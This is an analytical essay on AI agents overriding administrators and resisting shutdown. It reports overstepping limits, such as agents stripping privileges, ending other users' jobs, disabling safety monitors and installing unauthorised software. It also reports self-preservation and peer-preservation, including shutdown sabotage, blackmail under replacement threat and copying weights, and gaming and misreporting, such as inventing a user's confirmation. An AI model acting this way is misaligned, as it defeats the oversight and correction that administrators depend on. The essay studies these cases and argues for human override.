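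One instance of Mythos Preview had full administrator's rights on a shared machine and considered taking away the other two users' privileges. It thought the accounts might belong to people, and called the move "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless conflict over deployments that would leave the production system unusable.

An account name such as "u2" doesn't show whether a person or a program uses it. An agent willing to lock out unknown accounts without first checking who uses them will eventually lock out a person. The methods the agents used to win by force, such as removing privileges, locking accounts and refusing logins, would work just as well on an administrator.

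The reasoning that Anthropic quotes also doesn't mention that the instance could have ended its part in the war by no longer deploying its own version. The instance was one of the parties making the production system unusable. An administrator might accept that a brief lockout is better than an unusable system, and defensive software relies on a similar comparison, but that comparison leaves out the option to stop deploying.

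This kind of conflict has also happened by accident. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 agents some mathematics problems, and a fault sometimes started several of them in the same working directory, with shared files and a shared usage limit. According to the *System Card* for that model, Anthropic's published account of its tests, many of the agents ended other agents' processes and tried to protect their own. Some of this behaviour was based on a wrong guess that a safety filter was ending the processes. Sharing a directory and a usage limit led to the conflict even though nobody had given the agents conflicting goals.

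William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects that as developers train models harder on long tasks, subtler mistakes could cause such conflicts, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, he warns that the obvious remedy, training agents to resist manipulation by other agents, could also tie them more firmly to their current goals and so make them less corrigible, or less disposed to accept correction and interruption. He adds that very few of developers' published safety tests involve several agents. The migration experiment is therefore a rare source of evidence, and it comes from the company that makes the models.

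### One evaluation to end, and everyone's ended

The clearest real case of a language-model agent stopping other people's work involved no hostility. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how a researcher at the company asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation, a test job that was running on a server and no longer produced useful results. The model ended it in a way that took down all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, even though it had received specific warnings to be careful about this.

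The other researchers had started their jobs legitimately and had authority over them, so they were in effect the administrators of those jobs, and the agent overrode them. No rival had provoked the agent. It carried out the instruction, but its method affected much more than the job the researcher had named. The server allowed this because the agent's permissions also covered the other jobs. Xie and colleagues observed that on shared machines, having permission to end a program does not show who owns it.

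Anthropic calls the action reckless, meaning that a model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense limits on what it may do. After an investigation, the company was fairly confident that such incidents came from attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means, without any hidden goal. That is somewhat reassuring about the model's aims, but the action could still have stopped a researcher's evaluation halfway, and Anthropic describes those jobs as costly.

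*Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, describes a smaller case of disproportionate action. An agent trying to keep a message confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client. Its owner lost the service, and the message may still have been accessible, since the agent did not properly check that the sensitive information was gone.

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model up to that time and also as probably its riskiest. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. System card figures reported by Failure First, a research site, support the claim that the model is more careful. In a test for destructive actions, Mythos Preview took them in 0.8% of cases, compared with 8.2% for the older Opus 4.6. If both models did the same amount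 of work, Mythos Preview would cause more total harm only if its incidents were, on average, more than about ten times as damaging. But people trust the better model with wider permissions and watch it less closely, so it has more opportunities to do serious damage.

Before Anthropic let staff use the model widely from 24 February 2026, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment, its first such review, and the model passed. Anthropic later explained that long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred, are hard to imitate in its automated tests. A shared evaluation server and a database in the middle of an upgrade are examples of such settings.

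Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response. It reports that the final version of Mythos Preview improved greatly, though it still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake. The improvement did not fully carry over to the next generation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a somewhat higher rate of reckless or destructive actions for Mythos 5 than for Opus 4.8. In some cases, the model interpreted users' permissions far too liberally. Measurements of its internal activity suggest that it sometimes represented an action as a transgression while carrying it out. If so, telling such an agent more about what it may not do will not always prevent these actions.

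### A filler word taken for permission

The university laboratory's main agent, which had wide permissions, misjudged whether it had approval to act. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* reconstructs the incident from logs and messages. The main agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recommended installing a tool for software developers immediately. A reviewing agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, objected that nobody had examined the tool's security. The head of the laboratory agreed to hold off. The reviewing agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the instruction.

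About six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. The head, who is bilingual, replied "continué", meaning roughly "keep talking". The agent said it would install the tool "with your approval" and began in the same turn, before anyone could object.

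Each time a step failed, the agent tried something that required wider privileges. It installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the register of its own skills, which removed the 17 original skills from the index. It then installed a package system-wide and tried to run a command with administrator's rights, which the computer blocked. About twelve minutes after asking for the day's insights, the head noticed what was happening and wrote "Stop", and the agent stopped.

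The human override worked, but it came too late to prevent the damage. The agent had already reached the limit of its permissions, so the case is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to the override with more left to do. The reviewing agent found the system-wide package about 18 hours later and removed it. People found the 107 components and the damaged register only days later, when they examined the system in detail.

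The agent overrode a legitimate administrator's decision not to install the tool, although nobody was upgrading anything that night. It had the relevant information, since it had acknowledged the stand-down instruction that day. Cuadros and Maiga, who published the case, suggest that the agent weighed its instructions wrongly. It had general encouragement to be resourceful before asking for help and a specific instruction to leave this tool alone. The forwarded thread may have made the encouragement seem more relevant.

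They offer this as a description of the failure and don't claim to have found the mechanism. They are also cautious about the agent's later explanation of its behaviour, which seems right, because a language model can explain an action plausibly whether or not the explanation is true. The laboratory had contributed to the confusion by giving the agent contradictory guidelines without saying which took priority.

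### Sorting the cases by cause

An agent can cause damage without overriding an administrator. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. Unless the deletion disrupted an administrator's work, it was a destructive error rather than an override. Backups and tighter permissions protect against both, but telling an agent about planned maintenance helps only when an administrator has plans the agent could disrupt.

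In October 2026, OpenAI revealed that agents doing internal coding work had disabled safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. In one case, they did so after interpreting an instruction not to send messages as covering security alerts.

| Cause | Case | What the agent wrongly took for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong scope | The evaluation shutdown at Anthropic | Ending every similar job was an acceptable way to end one |
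| Over-literal reading | The alerts at OpenAI | A ban on messages applied to warnings for the security team |
| Assumed hostility | The migration experiment | Whoever changed the backend meant to obstruct the agent |
| Assumed permission | The installation at the university laboratory | A conversational filler counted as approval |

The classification is rough because one case can have several causes. For example, each agent in the migration experiment also read its order too literally, as if the choice of language mattered more than a working backend. Placing the OpenAI case under over-literal reading is provisional, because OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation for its agents' behaviour, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

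Even so, the causes call for different corrections. An agent that misunderstands its scope may stay within its limits if they are stated precisely. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an OpenAI model strayed beyond its authorised targets much less often once its instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. The warnings to Mythos Preview did not prevent the evaluation shutdown. Anthropic does not give their wording, but a general request for care, unlike a list of permitted jobs, leaves the agent to work out which actions are dangerous.

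More precise wording is less likely to fix over-literal reading. An agent that applies a ban on messages to security alerts is ignoring the ban's purpose, and it could misapply a longer list of bans in the same way. Stating the purpose would probably help more, for instance by explaining that colleagues should not receive chat messages about unfinished work.

Assumed hostility is perhaps the easiest cause to correct, because the conflict in the migration experiment often ended once the agents understood that the others were following orders. At the ticket company, a notice on the server giving the administrator's name and the planned finishing time might have the same effect, although an impostor could leave one too. Correcting assumed permission requires a clear answer to a clear question, and a refusal that stays in force. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that the computer enforce an earlier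 refusal, because later messages may outweigh a refusal that exists only as a message.

Anthropic investigated cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were operating on the real internet and found two recurring problems. One was recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which the model disregarded or misinterpreted evidence that the systems it was dealing with were real.

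Biased reasoning is a particular worry for maintenance because an agent could find the calendar entry for the upgrade and explain it away, for example by deciding that the work must have finished early. Recklessness applies to all four rows of the table. Everyone who works on computers occasionally misjudges an instruction or a colleague's intentions, but the mistake becomes an override when the agent takes a step that is hard to reverse without checking whether it has understood correctly.

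### What the incidents show about frequency

Nearly all of these cases became public because the organisation that ran the agent chose to report them. Such reports are good evidence that these incidents can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. The evaluation shutdown, for example, shows that an agent can fail to respect other users' work despite specific warnings, and that a model can pass a 24-hour review and still cause this kind of trouble.

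Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents with Mythos Preview in the six weeks between the start of wide internal use and the publication of the system card. It did not say how many tasks the model carried out in that time. The incidents were of several kinds, including leaks of information and the use of credentials the model was not supposed to have, and nearly all of them involved early versions. The count therefore does not give a rate of agent overrides, either for those versions or for the model Anthropic's partners received.

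The rates that Anthropic does give are low. It reports that early versions of Mythos Preview tried to conceal a forbidden action in under 0.001% of interactions. It also reports that the later Mythos 5.1 took unwanted actions in service of the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). The two figures count different acts in different units, so they don't show that one model was safer than the other.

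A low overall rate can also hide a high rate during maintenance. An override requires both a conflict with an administrator's work and an agent that resolves the conflict the wrong way, so

overall override rate = share of completions with a conflict × share of conflicts in which the agent overrides.

Suppose that one completion in 1,000 occurs while an administrator's work is in the agent's way, and that the agent overrides the administrator in 5% of those cases. The overall rate is then 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.005%, which is below 0.01%. But the administrator, who meets the agent only when there is a conflict, would still be overridden in one conflict out of 20. The migration experiment has the opposite limitation. It measures what happens in a conflict, but every run is set up to include one, and that conflict is unusually hard to resolve.

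Differences in detection also distort the figures. In the university laboratory, a routine review found one unauthorised package and missed 107 other components. An organisation that examines its logs closely will report more incidents than one that does not, even if their agents behave identically. The number of incidents a company discloses is therefore not a reliable measure of how safe its agents are, even if that number is zero. Companies also have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents quiet, and some have reasons to publicise them, such as supporting a case for regulation or showing how capable their models are.

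A company that tries an agent for a short time may see no incidents even if they are fairly frequent. The university laboratory's agent had run for about two weeks with the same access and no comparable incident on record. If such incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the highest daily rate still plausible at the 95% level after n days without one is about 3/n. For 14 days this is 0.21 a day, so two weeks without an incident could not have ruled out a rate of one every five days.

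The same rule applies to maintenance sessions. To show with 95% confidence that an agent overrides administrators in fewer than one session in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 sessions in a row without an override. The ticket company upgrades its database perhaps once a year, so it will never collect that evidence from its own operations. It would have to rely on tests that repeatedly put agents in the middle of other people's maintenance.

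## Whether agents resist being stopped or replaced

Some of the best-known tests of agents during maintenance involve maintenance on the agent itself, when an administrator wants to stop or restart it, or replace it with a newer version. Suppose the ticket company plans to replace its monitoring agent on a quiet evening. At 21:30 the administrator tells the agent to stop. At 21:35 it is still compiling the weekly report it began an hour earlier.

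The administrator can see that the order had no effect, but not why. The agent may have misunderstood the order, for example by thinking "stop" referred to the alerts rather than to the agent itself. It may have understood the order but given the report priority. Or it may have acted to preserve itself, meaning to stay in operation whatever its current task, which doesn't assume that it feels anything.

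The remedy depends on why an agent resists being stopped or replaced. Clear instructions should fix a misunderstanding, while an agent that puts its task first needs a rule that stopping takes priority. Neither remedy would be reliable against an agent that acts to preserve itself. The table shows what each explanation predicts when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Cause | The order becomes clearer | The order comes after the task is finished | The agent learns that a successor will replace it |
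| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misunderstanding | The agent complies | The agent may still misread the order | Little changes |
| Task first | The agent complies if the order ranks above the task | The agent complies | Little changes |
| Self-preservation | Resistance may fall but tends to persist | Resistance continues | Resistance grows |

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

The most discussed experiments come from Palisade Research, a group that works on keeping AI under human control. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave language models a series of simple math problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that the computer it was running on would shut down. The model had enough access to interfere with the shutdown program, and the researchers counted how often it did.

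OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. With that many runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 86%. The researchers hadn't told o3 to accept a shutdown, so they added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without it.

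Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, since a model cannot finish the problems if it accepts the shutdown. So the researchers tried four clearer wordings. In the mildest, they told the model to accept a shutdown even with the task unfinished. In the strongest, they said that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's models often still disabled the program. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it even with the task unfinished.

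When the researchers warned that the computer held the model's only copy and that it would "never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model tested. This looks like self-preservation, although the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction. The models' own explanations did little to clarify why they resisted. Many said they had wanted to finish the task, but some claimed they had been instructed to override the shutdown, when they had been instructed to do the opposite.

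The models sabotaged the shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was among the developer's standing instructions, where a company would naturally put such a rule, than when it was in the user's message. This was unexpected because OpenAI trains its models to rank a developer's standing instructions above a user's messages. Schlatter and colleagues could not explain the result.

Palisade later tested thirteen models in a larger study, which the philosopher David Thorstad reviews critically in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to comply. With one, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and in 2% when told that the instruction took priority over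 everything else.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* differs on Grok 4, reporting that its resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The two accounts may describe different conditions, perhaps with the instruction in different positions, so the Grok 4 figures need more caution than the others.

Thorstad thinks the study gives little reason to fear a catastrophe. The models did no harm by continuing to solve problems, the study used a single task, and one of the thirteen models accounts for most of the resistance that occurred despite an instruction to stop. These are good points about catastrophe, but an agent that ignores a plain instruction to stop in 72% of runs is still unfit for the ticket company's servers, even if it is only trying to finish a report.

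All of these rates describe models that their developers have since replaced. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a newer demonstration with a robot controlled by a language model. Resistance again fell with explicit instructions to allow a shutdown, but it did not disappear in simulated trials.

### The objection that the instructions were ambiguous

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the same situation by rebuilding Palisade's set-up from published transcripts. A model had to request each problem with a command, and the third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down. Only an immediate request for the next problem counted as compliance. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each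 condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown ranked above all else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace this one | 100% |
| Original wording, but the shutdown came after the task | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the problem, because much of what counted as non-compliance was fairly innocent, such as submitting answers early or saving results. An administrator might want an agent to save its work before it stops.

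The last two rows are the best evidence against self-preservation. If Gemini had been trying to survive, it should have resisted more when told it would be replaced, and it should also have resisted after finishing the problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run (500 each) when the team gave them the clearer wording and when the shutdown came after the task.

However, "ambiguity" here covers two causes. One is that Gemini put its task first. The team read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting, and whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it had written that it needed to complete its task or at least keep its progress. The other is misunderstanding. The team also noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it thought inaction counted as compliance, when only a further request would trigger the shutdown. The improved wording addressed both causes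 at once, so the rise from 84% to 100% does not show how much each contributed.

Gemini also seems to have treated the shutdown as a puzzle at times. In 89% of the non-compliant runs with an advance instruction, it raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. An agent at the ticket company would have less reason to treat a shutdown notice this way, unless it had learned in training to treat every obstacle as part of an exercise.

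A perfect score in 1,000 runs is strong evidence, but by the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a company that restarted its agents ten times a day would see about eleven refusals a year. Google DeepMind says its wording might fail in a modified environment.

Palisade replied in Live Science that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour can be the whole explanation, since some models went on resisting under the strictest wording. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wordings in its own set-up and confirmed that they worked less well than the team's wording. It concludes that models are very sensitive to wording, but concedes that both groups' results leave room for a mild preference to keep running. The groups therefore disagree only about the resistance that remains after clear instructions, which was small for most of the models but considerable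 for Grok 4 until the wording became extreme.

A commenter on Schlatter and colleagues' post ran his own experiment. He suspected that these models behave as they did in training, where a hidden grader rewards finished tasks, so he rewrote the instructions to award points for a shutdown and none for further work. Resistance fell to zero in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and to one in 100 for codex-mini. When he added a warning like Palisade's that the model would never run again, no model resisted in more than two runs out of 100. He had adjusted the wording using two of the models, but not o3, so the results for those two probably overstate how well it works. The experiment supports the view that these models put the task first.

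Others think clearer wording only hides the problem. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its work, and obey only because an explicit instruction outweighs this. A member of the team replied that the model's tendencies to follow instructions and complete the current task explain all the results, without a general drive to survive. Both could be right about these experiments. The commenter's worry matters more in practice to an administrator, because an agent that depends on an explicit rule to obey will fail if that rule is missing.

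### Blackmail under threat of replacement

A 2025 Anthropic study seemed to offer more direct evidence of self-preservation. As Thorstad describes it, a model read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of runs, Grok 3 Beta and GPT-4.1 in 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 in 96%.

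The scenario was highly artificial. According to The Decoder, the models worked as email agents with sensitive company data and no human oversight, and the emails gave them both a motive and the means for blackmail. In a more extreme variant, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

The headline rates also don't isolate self-preservation, because when a model has a goal, resisting shutdown serves that goal as well as the model's survival. Anthropic ran a version in which replacement was the only threat, and some models still resorted to blackmail at times, which is harder to explain as only pursuing a goal.

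Critics traced even this to the wording of the instructions. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls, who pointed to a test suggesting that the behaviour depended on one line in the standing instructions about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Walls also noted that many real instructions will be badly written. Research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 supports his first point. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing without language stressing the importance of the model's goal, and that businesses' real instructions almost never contained such language. A company can search its own instructions for such phrases, which is much easier than determining a model's goals.

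The 2025 blackmail rates are also out of date. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail in these tests and score perfectly. Anthropic changed its training data and methods to achieve this. The scenario had also become famous by then, so familiarity with it could explain part of the improvement.

### How models behave in 2026

Developers now publish broader measurements, but these are hard to translate into a rate of compliance with shutdown orders. For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic ran about 2,900 test sessions with Claude Mythos 5. A second model scored each session on several dozen qualities, including unprompted self-preservation. Scores for self-preservation and most other misbehaviour the model initiated were very low, and close to those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

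The scoring model rates every session on every quality, including the many sessions in which nobody threatens to stop the agent. A low average can therefore hide frequent resistance in the few sessions that involve a shutdown. Overall override rates have the same problem. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the related question of what agents do when they meet a barrier such as a refusal of access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 19%. In a different test, a second model vetoed one of the agent's actions as unsafe. Sol tried to get round the veto in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI created both tests after it finished training Astra and ran them without the safeguards used in its products.

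Nobody threatened to switch off the agent in either test, so self-preservation is unlikely to explain the 19%. These figures measure how often an agent puts its task above a restriction, which may make them more useful to the ticket company than any blackmail rate. An agent that treats a refusal of access as an obstacle could well treat an order to stop the same way.

Models sometimes protect other models from being shut down. The 2026 paper *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In a typical trial, a model had to assess another model's work or manage its files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions described past dealings between the two models but never asked one to protect the other. All eight models protected the other in some runs, at rates of up to 99%.

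Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to another server in up to 97% of trials. It also disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it had information about another model, compared with 1% when it did not. A company that tests each agent alone could therefore underestimate its resistance to shutdown about thirtyfold.

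Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that her team doesn't know what caused these results. The researchers suggest that the models might be playing a role, imitating their training data or overgeneralizing a lesson about avoiding harm, but they don't rule out a real motive to preserve models. Putting the task first can't explain the results, because protecting the other model defeated the task. Misunderstanding is also unlikely, since Gemini 3 Flash wrote that it was weighing accurate scores against its partner's survival. Self-preservation alone doesn't explain the results, because in most trials the model that intervened was not the one at risk.

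Unlike the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to carry out tasks that would shut down its peer, called them unethical and argued for an appeals process. It is also the first model in the series for which Anthropic reports perfect scores on the blackmail tests, so a good result on those tests does not guarantee that a model will carry out an order to shut something down. Open refusal is still much easier to deal with than sabotage, because the administrator learns of it at once and can do the job another way.

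The trials were set in a fictional company, but the researchers ran some of them in two tools that businesses use to build agents. In those trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied its peer's weights. A company replacing an old agent would be wise not to have another agent that has worked with it carry out the retirement. It could use a simple script instead, which can do the job without reading the old agent's history.

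### Telling the explanations apart in the logs

If the ticket company's agent is still running at 21:35, the most useful record is of what it did in the five minutes after the order. An agent that misunderstood the order will usually have acted on its misreading, perhaps by switching off the alerts or waiting for a step it expected the administrator to take. In that case, a second order that names the program and the exact step should work.

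If the agent put its task first, its actions after the order will be steps towards finishing the report, and it will probably stop once the report is done. An agent trying to preserve itself would do things that don't help with the report, such as continuing to interfere with the shutdown after finishing its work. An agent that accepts a restart but resists permanent replacement would also be suspicious, provided that both orders were equally clear and came at similar points in its work.

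The agent's written reasoning is useful but weak evidence of motive. In one of Anthropic's blackmail runs, which Lawfare quotes, GPT-4.5 wrote of the "explicit imminent threat of termination to my existence". A sentence like that in the log would point to self-preservation, although a model playing a part might write the same words. The absence of such a sentence is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

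The order should be recorded where the agent cannot write. Anthropic found one case in which Mythos 5 invented a user's message confirming a change to an experiment and then made the change. If the only copy of the order is in the agent's notes, the administrator can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the order or made it up.

One incident will often fit more than one explanation. The Mythos 5 agents that protected their own processes while solving mathematics problems looked as if they were preserving themselves, but they also had unfinished work and were mistaken about who was stopping them. The company can learn more from trials in which it orders the agent to stop, both during tasks and when it is idle. If the agent resists only during tasks, that would suggest it puts its work first, an explanation that would be hard to sustain if it also resists when idle.

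A small number of such trials can reveal a serious problem. An agent that resisted 31% of orders even when idle would have about a 2% chance (0.69^10) of obeying ten in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent resists less than 1% of orders would take about 300 orders with no resistance. Given what happened with Gemini 3 Pro, the company should run some of the trials with its other agents present.

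## Why human override must remain possible

In most of the shutdown experiments, models stopped once the order was clear. Whether they should stop is a separate question, because an agent may have good evidence that the order is a mistake. Suppose that at 00:10 a defensive agent at the ticket company suspends the account running the upgrade because its activity looks like ransomware. The administrator orders the agent to stand down. If the agent is right, obeying will give an intruder access to the bookings.

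The argument for letting an administrator's order take effect has four premises. The agent's picture of the system can be wrong in ways it cannot detect. The administrator often knows what the agent is missing. An agent that can veto its own correction makes its errors permanent. Finally, a person who is accountable for the outcome must be able to decide it. If these premises are true, an authorised person must be able to stop the agent even when the agent calculates that stopping is wrong. It does not follow that the agent must ask before every action or obey anyone who gives it an order.

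### Errors the agent cannot detect

GitHub's Orchestrator read its data correctly but could not detect that maintenance had cut the connection. An agent may likewise be unable to detect that its goal is wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This design would have passed a check against the specification. Similarly, an agent that maximises uptime will count a cancelled security upgrade as a success.

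People also make mistakes, and some people are worse placed to judge than the machine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous systems, summarises the evidence that people who supervise automation defer to the machine when it is wrong, overrule it when it is right, and lose concentration when it rarely needs them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. Some certified flight-control systems even take control away from trained pilots.

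But the case for human override doesn't require people to be more accurate than the agent. A second check is useful if it fails for different reasons. An administrator may make a mistake because they are tired, while the agent may make one because an upgrade looks like ransomware. The toddler example is a reason to give the switch to a competent adult. The pilots are a harder case because they are competent, but engineers worked out in advance a narrow set of dangerous manoeuvres whose physics they understand. Nobody has a comparably complete description of what an administrator may legitimately do to a database.

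### The fact that only the administrator has

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew exactly what its owner wanted could lack "some key datum" and choose a course the owner knows to be disastrous. On the night of the upgrade, the agent is missing the administrators' plan.

Giving the agent the plan would prevent many conflicts, but not all of them, because plans change while people carry them out. At 00:40 the administrator may decide to abandon the upgrade and restart the old server, while the calendar still lists the upgrade until 02:30. An agent that follows the calendar would then work against her. Better information reduces how often anyone needs to override an agent, but the agent can't tell from that information whether it is complete.

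Speed is a more serious difficulty. Kott (2018) argues in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* that relying on human cyber defenders will be untenable on a future battlefield because events will move too fast for the few soldiers present. Ransomware in an office poses a milder version of the same problem.

This is a good argument against requiring approval before every action, but not against a power to stop the agent or reverse its actions afterwards. A defensive agent can suspend an account within a second and the administrator can restore it five minutes later, so the company benefits from both the agent's speed and her knowledge. That only works for reversible actions. An agent should wait for approval before deleting a backup, even if the delay causes problems. A later override also doesn't help when the damage is complete within seconds, as at Reddit, or when contact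 is lost. In those cases people have to exercise control beforehand by limiting what the agent can do.

### What a veto does to mistakes

Suppose the agent wrongly blocks one upgrade in a hundred. If the administrator can overrule it and needs 15 minutes to notice and remove the block, the error causes 15 minutes of avoidable downtime per hundred upgrades. If the agent can refuse the override, the block lasts until the agent's own evidence changes, which may not happen before the morning shift disconnects the machine at eight. In that case, the same error rate leads to nearly eight hours of downtime per hundred upgrades.

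Faulty goals persist for the same reason. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises one goal when its programmers meant to give it another. Even if the agent fully understands this, by default it has a reason to prevent the correction, because a future in which it pursues the other goal scores badly by its current goal.

A person who stops an agent that was right also makes a mistake, sometimes a serious one. But colleagues can discover that mistake and restart the agent, whereas an agent that refuses correction removes the means of finding and fixing its own mistakes.

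An agent that obeys anyone is dangerous in another way. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges.

Of the three things that agent did for the stranger, only the shutdown was a stop. The agent also took new actions, deleting files and transferring privileges, using its owner's permissions. Someone who can only stop the ticket company's agent can deprive the company of the agent's work, but someone who can command it can do anything its permissions allow, including copying every customer's details. A company can therefore sensibly separate the right to stop an agent from the right to command it, and give the first to many more people.

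Even the right to stop an agent shouldn't extend to everyone in every case. Perez describes the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press although a sudden stop can injure riders. That trade-off is reasonable for an escalator, but an intruder wants a defensive agent switched off, and an abrupt stop may leave a database half migrated.

An agent can refuse an order without overriding the administrator. For example, it can decline to delete customer records because the order looks unlawful, as long as the administrator can still delete them herself or switch the agent off. Locking the records so that she can't delete them would be an override.

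### Someone who can answer for the decision

If the upgrade fails, the company owes refunds and the administrator may lose her job. The agent faces no comparable consequence. Holding a person responsible for an outcome she could not change is unfair, and it also removes the incentive to get the decision right. Perez adopts the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she does not control.

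A sceptic could use the same term against human override, because a formal right to intervene may exist mainly so that there is somebody to blame. In a study that Perez cites, Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies and concluded that they lend legitimacy to automated systems through a human check that people cannot perform. Even a simple, effective switch can go unused. In February 2026 a man became caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died.

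These are reasons to make override work in practice, since removing it would leave nobody able to intervene. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people mostly lacked the legal authority in cases of informational or economic harm, and the technical capacity in cases involving agentic systems. The proportions are rough, because they depend on which incidents people report and on the models' judgement. Still, they suggest that appointing a responsible person achieves little if she has no technical means of stopping the program. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, but according to Perez it does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence.

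### The off-switch game

An agent might accept all this and still ask why it should defer on a particular night. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied that question with a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off. It aims for the best result for the human but is uncertain how good or bad the action would be for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the original game as one of incomplete information, in which chance sets the value of the action and only the human learns it.

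Take the agent that is considering whether to block the upgrade. Blocking is worth +10 if the session is an intruder's and −30 if it is legitimate, and doing nothing is worth 0. All of these figures are illustrative. If the agent puts the probability of an intruder at 80%, then

value of acting alone = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Now suppose the agent can ask a human who gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever kind of session it is. She correctly blocks an intruder with probability 1 − e and wrongly blocks legitimate work with probability e, so

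value of asking = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e.

If the human never errs, asking is worth 8, which is 6 more than acting alone. The extra 6 is the loss the agent avoids by not blocking legitimate upgrades. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent never does worse by deferring to a rational human, because it in effect gains the information in the human's decision. It does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

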